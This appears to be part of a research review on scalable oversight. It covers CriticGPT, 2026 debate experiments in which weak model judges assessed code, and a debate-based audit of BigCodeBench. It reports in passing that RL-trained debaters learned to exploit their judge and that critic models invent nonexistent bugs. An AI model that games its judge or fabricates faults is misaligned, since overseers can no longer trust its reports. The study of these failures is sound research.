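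McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with each. To train it, they needed programs with known bugs, and they made them in a step they call tampering:

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written and edited it to introduce a subtle bug.
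2. The contractor described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the program three times and was supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once.
4. The contractor ranked several critiques of the altered program, including the description from step 2.

The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to score well with it. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed much more when they had a recorded description of a specific bug to compare the critiques with.

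McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with human reviewers from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Raters who did not know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the reviewers' in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. On inserted bugs, they preferred models' critiques to the reviewers' in more than 80% of comparisons. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely beat these models. They attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to writing fewer comments, and then to unfamiliar libraries and difficult bugs.

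Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to hard contest problems. The contractors saw two programs, one that passed the test suite and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the passing one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, because they had sampled many programs to find one that passed but gave the critic one attempt at each. As with AlphaCode, sampling so many programs may also have let some wrong ones pass the tests.

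### A critic finds mistakes in accepted labels

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% received similarly poor ratings.

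This is an early case of a critic auditing a label. A person had approved the answer, the critic gave a reason to doubt the approval, and another person judged that reason. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. The reviewers had also read the critique before deciding, so some may have accepted a problem that was not there. Even so, the critic directed people to hundreds of answers that they then downgraded.

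### Critics also invent flaws

McAleese and colleagues found that models asked to find faults in code reported nonexistent ones much more often than human reviewers did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In one example they print, CriticGPT makes two detailed security complaints about a short encryption program, and at least one is false. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug.

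Their reply was to make the trade-off adjustable. The critic begins a critique by quoting part of the program, and a search procedure generates four ways of continuing and keeps the best two. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it chooses the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λh*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages, and *λ* is a weight that the user sets. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. Users can change it without retraining the critic.

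McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting produces the best training data. The best choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In a benchmark audit, a false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time if the reviewer recognises it, and corrupts a label if not. In the experiments, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted some of them, and the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate of invented bugs as quite high, and they tested mostly short programs, where a reviewer can check a complaint fairly quickly.

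### Every score depends on a label

Each of these studies needed a record of the right answers to score a judge or critic. A planted bug is fairly reliable as a record because the person who inserted it wrote it down. But the program may have other bugs, so people still had to decide whether the critic's other complaints were true. Khan and colleagues kept only questions for which every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the labelled answer and called the question unambiguous. Kenton and colleagues left out one subject that lacked clear answers, but otherwise largely relied on their datasets' labels.

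Some of those labels were wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 300 questions from GSM8K, the source of the coding task. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, 9% in total, although their text gives the error rate as 5%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that Kenton and colleagues also used. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

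Errors at this rate need not spoil a comparison. Suppose a judge picks the truly correct one of two answers with probability *a*, and the label names the wrong one for a share *e* of the questions. If the judge is equally accurate on all of them, its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With *e* at 5%, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 77%. Both scores are below the judges' true accuracy, but the better judge still scores higher.

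Comparing judges with and without a critic can mislead when the critic's arguments have most effect on mislabelled questions. A judge who accepts a correct argument against a wrong label is marked wrong, where a judge without a critic might have been marked right. The early 2026 experiments with debates about code used labels from tests, so this problem could affect their results.

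## February 2026: debate appears to mislead judges of code

In February 2026, Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako published *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* on the web forum LessWrong. They used debates about code and logic puzzles to test whether arguments from a stronger model help a weaker model judge an answer when the judge can already see the whole task. The arguments mostly didn't help, and on the coding tasks debate seemed to make one judge much worse at catching wrong programs.

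Most earlier experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend. Elasky and Nakasako instead let every participant choose its own position, because they did not want a method that would train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. The judge could find both participants right or both wrong. They also replaced the multiple-choice questions used in earlier work with tasks whose answers a program can check.

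### Seven formats and two kinds of task

The coding tasks came from BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that each ask for a Python function, with an average of 5.6 tests per task. Elasky and Nakasako made a cleaned version, BigCodeBench+, and counted a program as correct if it passed the tests. The other tasks came from ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

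They compared seven ways of presenting a task to the judge:

| Format | Answers the judge sees | Speeches the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proposer debate | Two | Both proposers', responding to each other |
| One-proposer debate | One | The proposer's and a critic's |
| Two-proposer consultancy | Two | Both proposers', without any interaction |
| One-proposer consultancy | One | The proposer's |
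| Two answers, no transcript | Two | None |
| One answer, no transcript | One | None |
| Direct question answering | None; the judge solves the task | None |

GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and speeches that GPT-5-nano judged, and Qwen3-8B wrote those that Qwen3-4B judged. All four models are small, and the judge is the weaker model in each pair.

The participants first wrote their answers and then gave two rounds of speeches. They spoke simultaneously in each round, so in a two-proposer debate, a participant's first speech could respond to the other's program but not to the other's arguments. Only the second speech could answer an objection.

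There were 16 comparisons between debate and the matching consultancy, one for each combination of two sets of tasks, two pairs of models, one or two proposers, and one or four versions of each speech. When the debater wrote four versions, the highest-scoring one went into the transcript, while the answers stayed the same.

The coding tasks were much easier for both models than the ARC-AGI tasks. Both GPT-5-mini answers were correct in 82% of the coding rounds and 44% of the ARC-AGI rounds. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 67% and 6%.

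### The judge does better without the speeches

Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. It did worst with two proposers, where it significantly lowered the judge's accuracy in six of the eight comparisons and made no detectable difference in the other two.

When Elasky and Nakasako removed all the speeches and showed the judge only the answers, its verdicts were as accurate as before, or more so, in nearly every condition. They think this is probably their most important finding. On the coding tasks, judges without a transcript were significantly more accurate than judges in either form of debate. Judges did better when they saw a stronger model's answer than when they solved the task alone, but seeing models argue about the answer gave no measurable further benefit.

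The most striking figures come from the coding tasks with the GPT-5 models and two proposers, where the judge's rate of wrong endorsements was 30% with no transcript, 39% in consultancy and 90% in debate. When both programs had failed the tests, the judge was counted as right only if it rejected both, which it did in 62% of consultancy rounds and 11% of debate rounds.

These two results measure nearly the same thing, because a judge who rejects both wrong programs in 11% of rounds endorses at least one in the other 89%. The equivalent figure for consultancy is 38%.

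They also describe a minority of rounds, since both programs were correct in 82% of rounds and every wrong program came from the remaining 18%. A judge who approved every program without reading it would have been right in 82% of rounds while approving every wrong program. Overall accuracy can therefore look respectable even when a judge rarely rejects a program.

Elasky and Nakasako also compared the two-proposer verdicts, question by question, with the verdicts given without a transcript. Consultancy changed 4.6% of them. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict less accurate. So in every 100 verdicts, debate made about 16 less accurate and improved at most five.

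### Harder puzzles and better speeches

Debate's only win over consultancy was on ARC-AGI, with the GPT-5 models, a single proposer and four versions of each speech. Choosing the best of the four raised the judge's accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1% and lowered it in consultancy from 78.0% to 75.0%, a shift of 10.5 points in debate's favour. The shift was 8.8 points with the Qwen models on the same puzzles. On the coding tasks with a single proposer, selection shifted the comparison towards consultancy by about two points for each pair of models. None of the four comparisons with two proposers shifted significantly.

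Elasky and Nakasako suggest that speeches vary more in quality in debate than in consultancy, so selecting among them can improve debate more. In the winning condition, selection also cut debate's rate of wrong endorsements by 14.7 points and left consultancy's about the same. They consider the ARC-AGI results more informative about debate's potential, because GPT-5-mini solved so many of the coding tasks that no format had much room to improve on another.

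If selecting good speeches helps, training debaters to give them might help more. Elasky and Nakasako call this idea speculative, because selection at the speech stage can't change the answers. They knew of no published work that had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train debaters with a weak judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that did so. The training raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

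In another result that favoured debate, one-proposer debate beat consultancy by 18.4 points on the hardest questions. This was in what Elasky and Nakasako call answer accuracy, not in the accuracy of the judge's verdict. They attribute the gain to the critic making the proposer address possible flaws. But their post doesn't define answer accuracy, and consultancy still led in verdict accuracy at every level of difficulty.

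### The explanation: credulous judges

Elasky and Nakasako concluded that the judges were too credulous. If two debaters have both written wrong programs, each still defends its own confidently and answers the other's objections, so the judge assumes that one of them must be right. In consultancy nobody is competing, and the judge keeps more of its initial scepticism. On this account, the judge has enough information but can't tell a convincing argument from a correct one, so further arguments give it more chances to be misled.

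Other research supports parts of this account. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models check feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so models tend to approve even without a debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models and privately asked each side after every round how likely it was to win. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83% by the final round, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their own chances above 75%. A judge who treats a debater's confidence as evidence will therefore often be misled.

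The explanation fits the study's numbers less well. In the two-proposer formats, consultancy and debate contain the same number of speeches, but consultancy raised wrong endorsements by nine points and debate by 60. The quantity of plausible argument can't explain that difference, so it must come from what the participants said once they could see each other's work.

The judge also probably wasn't looking for a single winner. If the 90% counts individual programs, a judge who picked one winner from each pair of wrong programs would score about 50% in those rounds. To reach 90%, it would have to approve both programs nearly every time. Elasky and Nakasako's preliminary data showed a bias towards calling both participants correct, which they list as a possible confound. They add that if judges mostly ignore what the debaters say, training the judges may matter more than training the debaters.

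A judge might well approve both programs if the debaters had little reason to attack each other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave up two-proposer debate for roughly this reason, as they explained in *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June 2026. When each debater's success depends only on the quality of its own answer, it gains nothing by engaging with the other's. Two debaters who are both wrong may endorse each other's programs, and a judge could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. The 90% figure therefore comes from a weak version of the zero-sum contest that Irving and colleagues proposed.

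### Other debates, other results

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found the opposite with debaters who chose which answer to defend. But in their debates, an opponent always argued for the other answer, and one of the two answers was always correct. Their debates therefore never included the case in which Elasky and Nakasako's judge did worst, where both answers were wrong.

Carro and colleagues assigned debaters a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. Human judges became more accurate after reading a debate, going from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results were mixed among the weaker models that served as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). So debate may fail to help a model judge, or may even make it less accurate, on questions unrelated to code or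 tests.

Debate can also sharply reduce wrong endorsements. *VeRA* (2026), a project on generating verified reasoning problems, used debate to classify 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. On average, a single GPT-5.2 judge accepted 24.7 wrong answers and rejected 27.7 correct ones per run, while the debate system accepted 3.0 and rejected 21.0. The comparison favours debate because the debate system used up to 25 model calls for each answer and the single judge used one. Even so, seeing a debate does not necessarily make a judge more lenient.

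Model judges are not always easily misled about code. In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* had six newer models review short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models approved just 1.0% of the buggy programs, as counted after the researcher checked disputed labels against the written requirements. Their task was easier than GPT-5-nano's because the programs were short and nobody was defending the bugs. Still, the February results came from two small judges and are a poor guide to how a stronger one would perform.

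### Disagreements lead to faulty tasks

While running the experiments, Elasky and Nakasako noticed that when two models disagreed about whether each other's programs were correct, the cause was often a real ambiguity in the task or a fault in its tests. Debates often revealed these problems where consultancy did not, but the accuracy figures did not capture this.

In the second-largest task, this could happen when one model drops repeated numbers and another keeps them. In consultancy, each model explains its own program and may never mention repeated numbers, because it has no reason to think of another reading. In a debate, each model sees a program that treats them differently and must say why its own treatment is right. If both can cite the same sentence in support, that sentence is probably ambiguous. This resembles differential testing, with the advantage that the models also explain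 the difference. But it only works when the models choose different readings, and two copies of GPT-5-mini will often choose the same one.

Elasky and Nakasako then went through BigCodeBench and found broken tests in 171 of its 1,140 tasks (15%) and ambiguous specifications in 208 (18%), though some tasks may have had both faults. They repaired what they could and released the result as BigCodeBench+ version 0.1.0. They suggested that debate might help check the quality of specifications even if it doesn't help a judge pick the right answer. Their evidence was informal, since they did not report how many of the faults they would have found by reading the tasks without transcripts.

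Repairing the benchmark raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, far more than any difference between formats on ARC-AGI. Some of the gain probably came from verdicts that had been right all along but marked wrong. However, a lenient judge's accuracy can also rise because more programs pass the tests. For example, the accuracy of a judge that approves every program equals the share of programs that pass. If clearer specifications and corrected tests raise that share from 60% to 82%, its accuracy rises by 22 points, although its judgement is no better. Separating the two effects would require the pass rates before and after the repair, or the judge's separate error rates for correct and incorrect programs.

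The February figures for code all rely on the tests to decide which programs are correct. A round counts as "both wrong" when both programs fail the tests, so a task with a test that no correct program can pass will always be counted that way. Some of the endorsements counted as wrong may therefore have been right. It is also unclear how much of the repair had been done before the main experiments. Elasky and Nakasako reported the results under the name BigCodeBench+, but Elasky and colleagues later wrote that the experiments used "BCB v0.1.2", and BCB is their abbreviation for the original benchmark. By then they attributed the 90% to faulty specifications and tests rather than credulous judges. But debate and consultancy used the same tests, so that explanation works only if the faults distorted the debate results far more than the consultancy results.

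## Spring 2026: debate transcripts used to audit BigCodeBench

The first repair of BigCodeBench was a by-product of the February experiments. By May 2026 the repair work had become a separate project, which Elasky began and Goyal finished. In an appendix to their paper on debate, Elasky and colleagues describe reviewing all 1,140 tasks again, using a debate about each task as evidence. They changed the description or the tests of 768 tasks, about two-thirds of the benchmark, and named the result BigCodeBench+ 1.0.0.

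### BigCodeBench and its known faults

The BigCode Project, an open research collaboration, published BigCodeBench in June 2024. The project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *bigcodebench*, describes the tasks as similar to HumanEval's but with much more complex instructions and more varied function calls. The model has to use Python libraries to draw charts, process files, analyse data or fetch web pages.

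Each task begins with a header that contains the library imports, any constants and the function's name. The docstring follows it with a written description that serves as the specification. The remaining parts are the reference solution and the tests.

Inspect's *BigCodeBench*, a guide to running the benchmark with the UK government's evaluation software, includes one of the tasks. The function must generate random ages for a department's employees and return their mean, median and mode. The docstring gives an example with a fixed random seed and the exact figures expected. A program that follows the written instructions but draws its random numbers in a different order can return different figures.

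The tests reportedly have 99% branch coverage, meaning they run nearly every branch of the code at least once. Coverage doesn't show whether the expected outputs are right or match the docstring.

The maintainers acknowledge several kinds of fault in their documentation, and they ask users to help fix them. They list flaky tests, network requests that time out, random seeds that nobody set, and "slightly biased instructions or overspecific test cases". Users have reported specific cases:

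- Task 1005 depends on a web address that now returns an error.
- Task 917 asks for a forecast from ARIMA, a statistical model, without fixing the model's settings. When Inspect's maintainers ran GPT-4o's program, it failed because it returned about 110.99 where the test expected 111.00.
- Tasks 211 and 215 replace a real web response with a stand-in object that has no proper status code. A program that checks whether the download succeeded will conclude that it failed.
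- Task 111's own reference solution failed some of its tests when Inspect's maintainers ran it locally.

Other faults are visible in the dataset itself. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, the first task's docstring describes the default input as the numbers from 1 to 10, but the function header sets it to `range(1, 3)`, which is just 1 and 2. The test of the default checks that the result is a positive number, which it would be with either input. But the function has to go through every ordering of the list, so a program that followed the docstring would face 3,628,800 orderings instead of two and might run out of time.

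### Why debate made the faults matter

Elasky and colleagues give a debate-specific reason to repair the benchmark. When the docstring and the tests differ, a critic gains by pointing out that a program will fail the tests, even if it follows the docstring. Nobody has that incentive in consultancy. The researchers therefore blame faulty tasks for February's 90% rate of wrong endorsements.

This argument does not explain the difference between debate and consultancy. A critic who persuades the judge to reject a program that fails the tests lowers the rate of wrong endorsements, because the benchmark also counts that program as wrong. Faulty tests raise the rate when the debaters and the judge all accept a reasonable program that fails the tests. Elasky and colleagues name this kind of mismatch as the largest source of false positives among their critics, but a judge could accept the same program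 just as easily without a debate.

The auditors' stated goal in repairing the tasks was for a program to pass the tests exactly when it meets the specification, whichever reasonable reading the programmer chose. They were not trying to make the tasks harder or easier. If they could not remove an ambiguity without changing the problem, they would exclude the task rather than silently choose a reading.

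### The five phases

1. **Transcript collection.** Models debate each original task. The transcript contains both debaters' programs, their arguments, and the results of running the tests on each program.
2. **Evaluation.** A model reads the transcript with the specification, the tests and the reference solution. It then fills in a structured form that covers whether the task is fair, what is wrong with it, and which changes would make it fair without altering its difficulty.
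3. **Triage.** The evaluating model also rates its confidence from 0 to 1. At 0.85 or above, the pipeline closes obvious cases automatically. It leaves fair tasks alone, and for unfair tasks with an easy fix it runs the proposed tests on the reference solution and queues the fix if they pass.
4. **Review.** The remaining tasks get individual attention. A reviewer rereads the transcript, works on the fix, and either proposes it or passes the task to a person.
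5. **Verification and release.** The pipeline runs each proposed fix against the reference solution again and releases the fixes in batches. It keeps every task's history so that users can undo a change or measure its effect.

Elasky and colleagues reason that if two debaters argue well and still disagree about a program, the specification or the tests are probably at fault. They treat the transcripts as "the diagnostic input, not the oracle", so the result of a debate did not decide any change to the benchmark.

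Models did most of this work. Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated most of the transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took those that Flash had failed to parse, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took those where both had failed. According to the appendix, this mixture prevents one model's biases from reaching the final dataset without an independent check. However, the second and third models did not check the evaluations that Flash completed. If Flash confidently called a task unfair and suggested an easy fix, the main check that followed was the run against the reference solution. That run can show that a fix breaks the reference solution, but not that the task was already fair.

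The confidence threshold has little evidence behind it. Elasky and colleagues gave five transcripts to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which agreed with the evaluator about fairness on all five. They used the same sample to set the threshold at 0.85, which they describe as conservative, and spot-checked some automatically closed cases before release. A sample with no mistakes can't show the confidence level at which the evaluator starts to make them. The appendix also doesn't report how many tasks were closed automatically or how many went to a person.

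### What the evaluator found

The evaluator could report several issues for one task. It reported 1,231 in total.

| Issue | Count | Meaning | Likely effect on a program's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous specification | 552 | The text has two or more reasonable readings | A program that follows the other reading fails |
| Test bug | 358 | A test crashes or demands something impossible | False fail |
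| Weak tests | 243 | A trivial or dummy program passes | False pass |
| Specification bug | 72 | The text contradicts itself or misdescribes the input or output | A program that follows the text may fail |
| Specification too easy | 6 | The text gives away details of the solution | None, but the task measures less |

Ambiguous text accounts for 45% of the issues and weak tests for only a fifth. More tests would therefore leave most of these faults in place, although the common diagnosis in 2023 was that benchmarks had too few. Elasky and colleagues gave low priority to the six tasks that leak their solutions because they weren't trying to make the benchmark harder.

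They graded 927 issues as major and 304 as minor. A major issue is one where a test rejects a valid program, or where two reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts. A minor issue might confuse a reader but wouldn't change the verdict. They don't report how many tasks have a major issue, but the totals imply at least 342, or 30% of the benchmark. The evaluator flagged 646 tasks, and at most 304 of those can have only minor issues, since each would need at least one. This lower limit assumes that the evaluator graded the issues correctly.

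A flagged task is one in which the evaluator reported at least one issue in phase two. A changed task is one whose specification or tests differ in the new version. The two groups overlap like this:

| Evaluator's verdict | Changed | Left alone | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 646 | 0 | 0 | 646 |
| Judged fair | 122 | 368 | 4 | 494 |
| All tasks | 768 | 368 | 4 | 1,140 |

Every flagged task was changed, so either the evaluator raised no false alarms in 646 attempts or the later phases didn't catch them. The second is more likely, because models readily invented faults in the 2024 critic experiments. A reviewer can always add a clarifying sentence to a task that was already clear, so the number of changes overstates the number of real faults by an unknown amount.

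The evaluator also missed some flawed tasks. Of the 494 it judged fair, later review changed or excluded 126, about a quarter. Most of the 122 changed tasks had tests that a trivial program could pass. The other four, tasks 354, 501, 814 and 1040, had ambiguities that no small rewrite could resolve. The later review may not have been the first to identify these four, because they were already on the exclusion list for the February version. With four tasks excluded, the new benchmark should contain 1,136, but the appendix gives the total as 1,140.

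The counts of test bugs and ambiguous specifications are more than double those Elasky and Nakasako reported in February for the same original benchmark. Whether a sentence is ambiguous depends on how hard the reader looks for a second meaning, and a model asked to look for one will often find it. Neither pair of counts should be read as a fixed property of BigCodeBench.

### Task 120: nine dates or ten

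This function returns a series of random dates between a start date and an end date. According to the docstring, the length of the series "matches the number of days in the specified range" and both endpoints are inclusive, so the range from 1 to 10 January contains ten days.

The original test requires this length:

`(end_date - start_date).days`

Python's subtraction counts the days that pass between the two dates, which gives 9. The GitHub user bajinsheng had already reported the discrepancy in an issue titled *[TaskRemoval/TaskRepair]*, arguing that the answer should be 10. Both debaters also thought the answer should be 10. The judge endorsed their programs, but their programs failed the test. On the natural reading of the docstring these were false fails, and the benchmark recorded the judge's endorsement as wrong.

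Elasky and colleagues kept the test and rewrote the text, which now sets the length at `(end_date - start_date).days` and adds that both endpoints remain possible values. These requirements are consistent because the dates are random, and a program can draw nine dates from ten possible days. The new rule is still slightly strange, because it requires an empty series when the range starts and ends on the same day, although there is one valid date to choose.

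The appendix doesn't explain why the test should take precedence over the text, but the pipeline made that outcome almost inevitable, because a fix had to pass when run on the reference solution. If the reference passes the original test, it returns nine dates and would have failed a corrected test that required ten, so fixing the test would have meant fixing the reference as well.

The new version works as a benchmark task because a model can now learn from the docstring what the test requires. But the revision changed the specification to match a test that probably contained an off-by-one mistake. Correcting the test instead would also have let researchers rescore programs that models wrote last year, whereas a corrected docstring only helps if models write their programs again.

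### Task 258: a constant that may not be missing

The header of this task defines a constant called `DATA`, which the function should read. According to Elasky and colleagues, the test file neither defines nor imports `DATA`, so every program fails the first test with a `NameError`, which Python raises when a name is undefined. One debater followed the specification, and the other defined `DATA` again inside the function and argued that this was safer, but both programs failed. The repair defines `DATA` in the test file and requires no change to the programs.

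The fault may lie partly in the harness, the software that runs the tests. BigCodeBench requires models to write self-contained code that starts with the header, including its constants, as the example printed by Inspect shows. In the records on Hugging Face, test classes call `task_func`, the function under test, without importing it. They can only work if the harness gives them access to the program's names, for instance by joining the program and the tests into one file. In a joined file, the tests could also use a `DATA` constant defined at the top of the program.

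The error that Elasky and colleagues describe would occur if the harness imported only the function from a separate file. It would also occur if the program moved `DATA` inside the function, because names defined there can't be accessed from outside. In that case, the second debater's "safer" choice would have caused the failure. The debater who followed the specification should have passed if the program and tests were joined in one file.

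The same uncertainty applies to the reference solution. If every program really fails, the reference fails too, and running it would have exposed the problem. If the reference passes in a joined file, the benchmark's tests were usable and the fault was in the setup. Defining the constant in the test file is a sensible precaution either way, but there may have been no benchmark bug to fix.

### Task 664: one band or several

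The third task is to plot monthly sales for several products, "highlighting variability with standard deviation shading". The shading is a band around a line, and its width shows how much the figures vary. The text doesn't specify whether to draw a band for each product or a single band around the average of all products. The tests are written for one band per product.

The first debater drew a single band, which the judge endorsed, but it failed the tests. The second drew a band for each product and passed the shading tests, but failed for an unrelated reason.

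That second failure came from a test of the marks along the horizontal axis. The test keeps only the positions that Python stores as integers, but the plotting library matplotlib normally stores them as decimals, such as 1.0 instead of 1. Elasky and colleagues found that on a Mac with matplotlib 3.8 or later, the test rejects every valid program, which would include the reference. The reference may well have passed on the maintainers' own machines with an older version, so part of this fault depends on the environment. Inspect's maintainers had a similar problem with task 227, which seems to need an audio library that their setup lacked.

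The repaired text requires one band per product, and the repaired test rounds the positions before checking them. Returning to the original library version might have fixed the second fault without any edit, but the new test should work with more versions.

Adopting the interpretation used in the tests is much easier to defend here than in task 120. The original text left the question of the bands open, so the added words settle it without contradicting anything. In task 120, the original text suggested ten, and the repair contradicted it.

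### Task 939: three files called "txt"

In the last example, a function cleans up file names by removing special characters. One test supplies three files whose cleaned names all come out as `txt`, and expects this result:

`['txt', 'txt', 'txt']`

Three files in one folder can't share a name, so both debaters added suffixes to the names. The judge endorsed both programs, but both failed the test.

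Elasky and colleagues describe the expected result as a state that no file system can produce without at least one file overwriting another. But the test checks the output, and a careless program can produce the expected output by renaming each file in turn, letting the second and third overwrite the ones before, and reporting `txt` three times. The same line of the old test therefore rejects programs that keep all three files (a false fail) and can accept one that destroys two of them (a false pass).

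The repaired test checks that the function returns three different names, each containing `txt` and made up only of letters and digits. It accepts names like `txt1` and `txtb` but rejects `txt_1`. Unless the specification bans underscores from the final name, the test adds a requirement that the specification doesn't contain.

No program, including the reference solution, can pass both versions of the test, since one requires three identical names and the other requires three different ones. If the reference solution passes the new test, as the pipeline requires, it must have failed the old one, and the original benchmark contained a task that its own reference solution did not solve. If it passed the old test, then either someone rewrote it or the pipeline's rule failed. The appendix doesn't specify which of these happened.

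### The reference solution as a second fallible oracle

Elasky and colleagues describe runs of the reference solution as "ground truth" for every proposed fix, reasoning that no improvement should break an implementation known to be good. The rule is valuable because it guarantees that at least one program passes each repaired task. In the original benchmark, that apparently did not hold on every machine.

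But the rule tests each fix against a single program, the reference solution *G*. If *A*(*T*′) is again the set of programs that pass the new suite *T*′, the pipeline accepts the suite only if

*G* ∈ *A*(*T*′).

If the reference gives a wrong answer for some input, it will fail a correct test of that input, and the pipeline will discard the test. A test that expects the wrong answer will survive the check, so model-written code may have to repeat the reference's mistake to pass the benchmark.

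It also misses tests that are too lenient, because the reference would pass even an empty test suite, and tests that are too strict in a way the reference happens to satisfy. In the second-largest-number task, with the reference that drops repeated numbers, the pipeline would accept a new test that requires 3 for [5, 5, 3] and reject one that requires 5. An evaluator who noticed the ambiguity would probably add "equal numbers count once" to the text. The text would then match the tests, but the task would include a requirement that its author may never have intended.

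This risk is greatest where the audit strengthened weak tests, because the reference was the only program that had to pass the new assertions. Earlier projects took more care at this step. AlphaCode's developers relied on agreement among 30 human-written programs, and the EvalPlus researchers rewrote the HumanEval references by hand. The BigCodeBench audit's transcripts contained two more programs for each task, and running the new tests on the ones that reviewers considered valid would have been an easy additional check. The appendix mentions no such step.

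### Nine out of ten known bugs

Elasky and colleagues tested whether the pipeline found real faults by comparing its results with the ten most-discussed bug reports from BigCodeBench's public issue tracker. The pipeline had flagged nine of the ten reported tasks without access to the reports.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the audit flagged 57% of all tasks and would have hit several of the ten by luck. Flagging tasks at random at that rate would catch nine or more of the ten about 3% of the time. The chance rises to about 12% if "flagged" includes every task the audit eventually changed or excluded. The result is still some evidence that the pipeline responds to real faults, but ten cases are too few to establish how many it misses. A match also means only that the pipeline flagged the same task, and it may not have found the same bug.

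The one it missed was task 211, with the faulty stand-in for a web response. Elasky and colleagues call this miss minor, but by their own definition it looks major, because a program that sensibly checks for a successful download will fail. A contributor had proposed a fix in 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project/bigcodebench issues and pull requests*.

The other check was the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 on five transcripts. Elasky and colleagues calculate that true agreement could be anywhere from 56.6% to 100%, and they present the comparison as a check that the evaluator's output wasn't absurd. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

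Neither check measures false alarms. Measuring them would require people to read a random sample of the flagged tasks, preferably mixed with unflagged ones so that the readers didn't know what to expect. The checks also don't support the claim that every remaining specification has a single reading. Holding the debates again on the repaired tasks and counting the remaining disputes would test that claim, but the appendix reports no such rerun. It also reports no scores for models or judges on version 1.0.0, and the paper's main experiments use other tasks.

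### Whether the debates were needed

The audit includes no comparison with a reader who has the specification, the tests and the reference solution but no transcript, so it can't show what the transcripts contributed. People can find such faults without transcripts. The GitHub user bajinsheng found the fault in task 120 by comparing the prompt with the test, and the engineers in OpenAI's *separating signal from noise coding evaluations* worked from the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch.

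The four worked tasks give mixed support for debate. In theory, disagreement between good debaters points to a faulty task. But in tasks 120 and 939, the debaters and the judge all agreed, and only the test results differed. Running the tests on two independently written programs would have revealed the same conflict without a debate. In task 258 every program reportedly failed, so running the reference solution should have been enough to reveal the problem.

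Task 664 is the example that best supports debate. The debaters produced different charts, both compatible with the task's text, and an evaluator could see from their arguments where their interpretations differed. Even here, a careful reader might have seen the difference from the two programs alone.

Debate also seems poorly suited to finding weak tests. If a buggy program passes, the test result supports the debater who wrote it, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong unless the opponent notices the bug. This may be why so many of the 122 tasks that the evaluator wrongly judged fair had weak tests.

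A fair trial would run the same evaluator three times on the same tasks. The first run would give it the specification, the tests and the reference solution. The second would add two programs and their test results, and the third would add the debaters' arguments. People who didn't know which run had produced each complaint would then decide whether it was real. Comparing the second and third runs would isolate the value of the arguments, the only part of the transcript that requires a debate.

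## How wrong test verdicts distort measurement and training

Faulty tests can make a judge's correct endorsements count as wrong. How much this matters depends on how often the tests are wrong and how well the models write code.

### A perfect judge can look bad

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p* is the share of programs that are truly correct.
- *b* is the false-fail rate, the share of correct programs that the tests reject.
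- *a* is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept.
- *t* is the share of correct programs that the judge endorses.
- *f* is the share of wrong programs that the judge endorses.

It also requires the assumption that judge and test errors are independent given the truth. This means the judge endorses correct programs at rate *t* and wrong programs at rate *f*, whether the tests accept or reject them.

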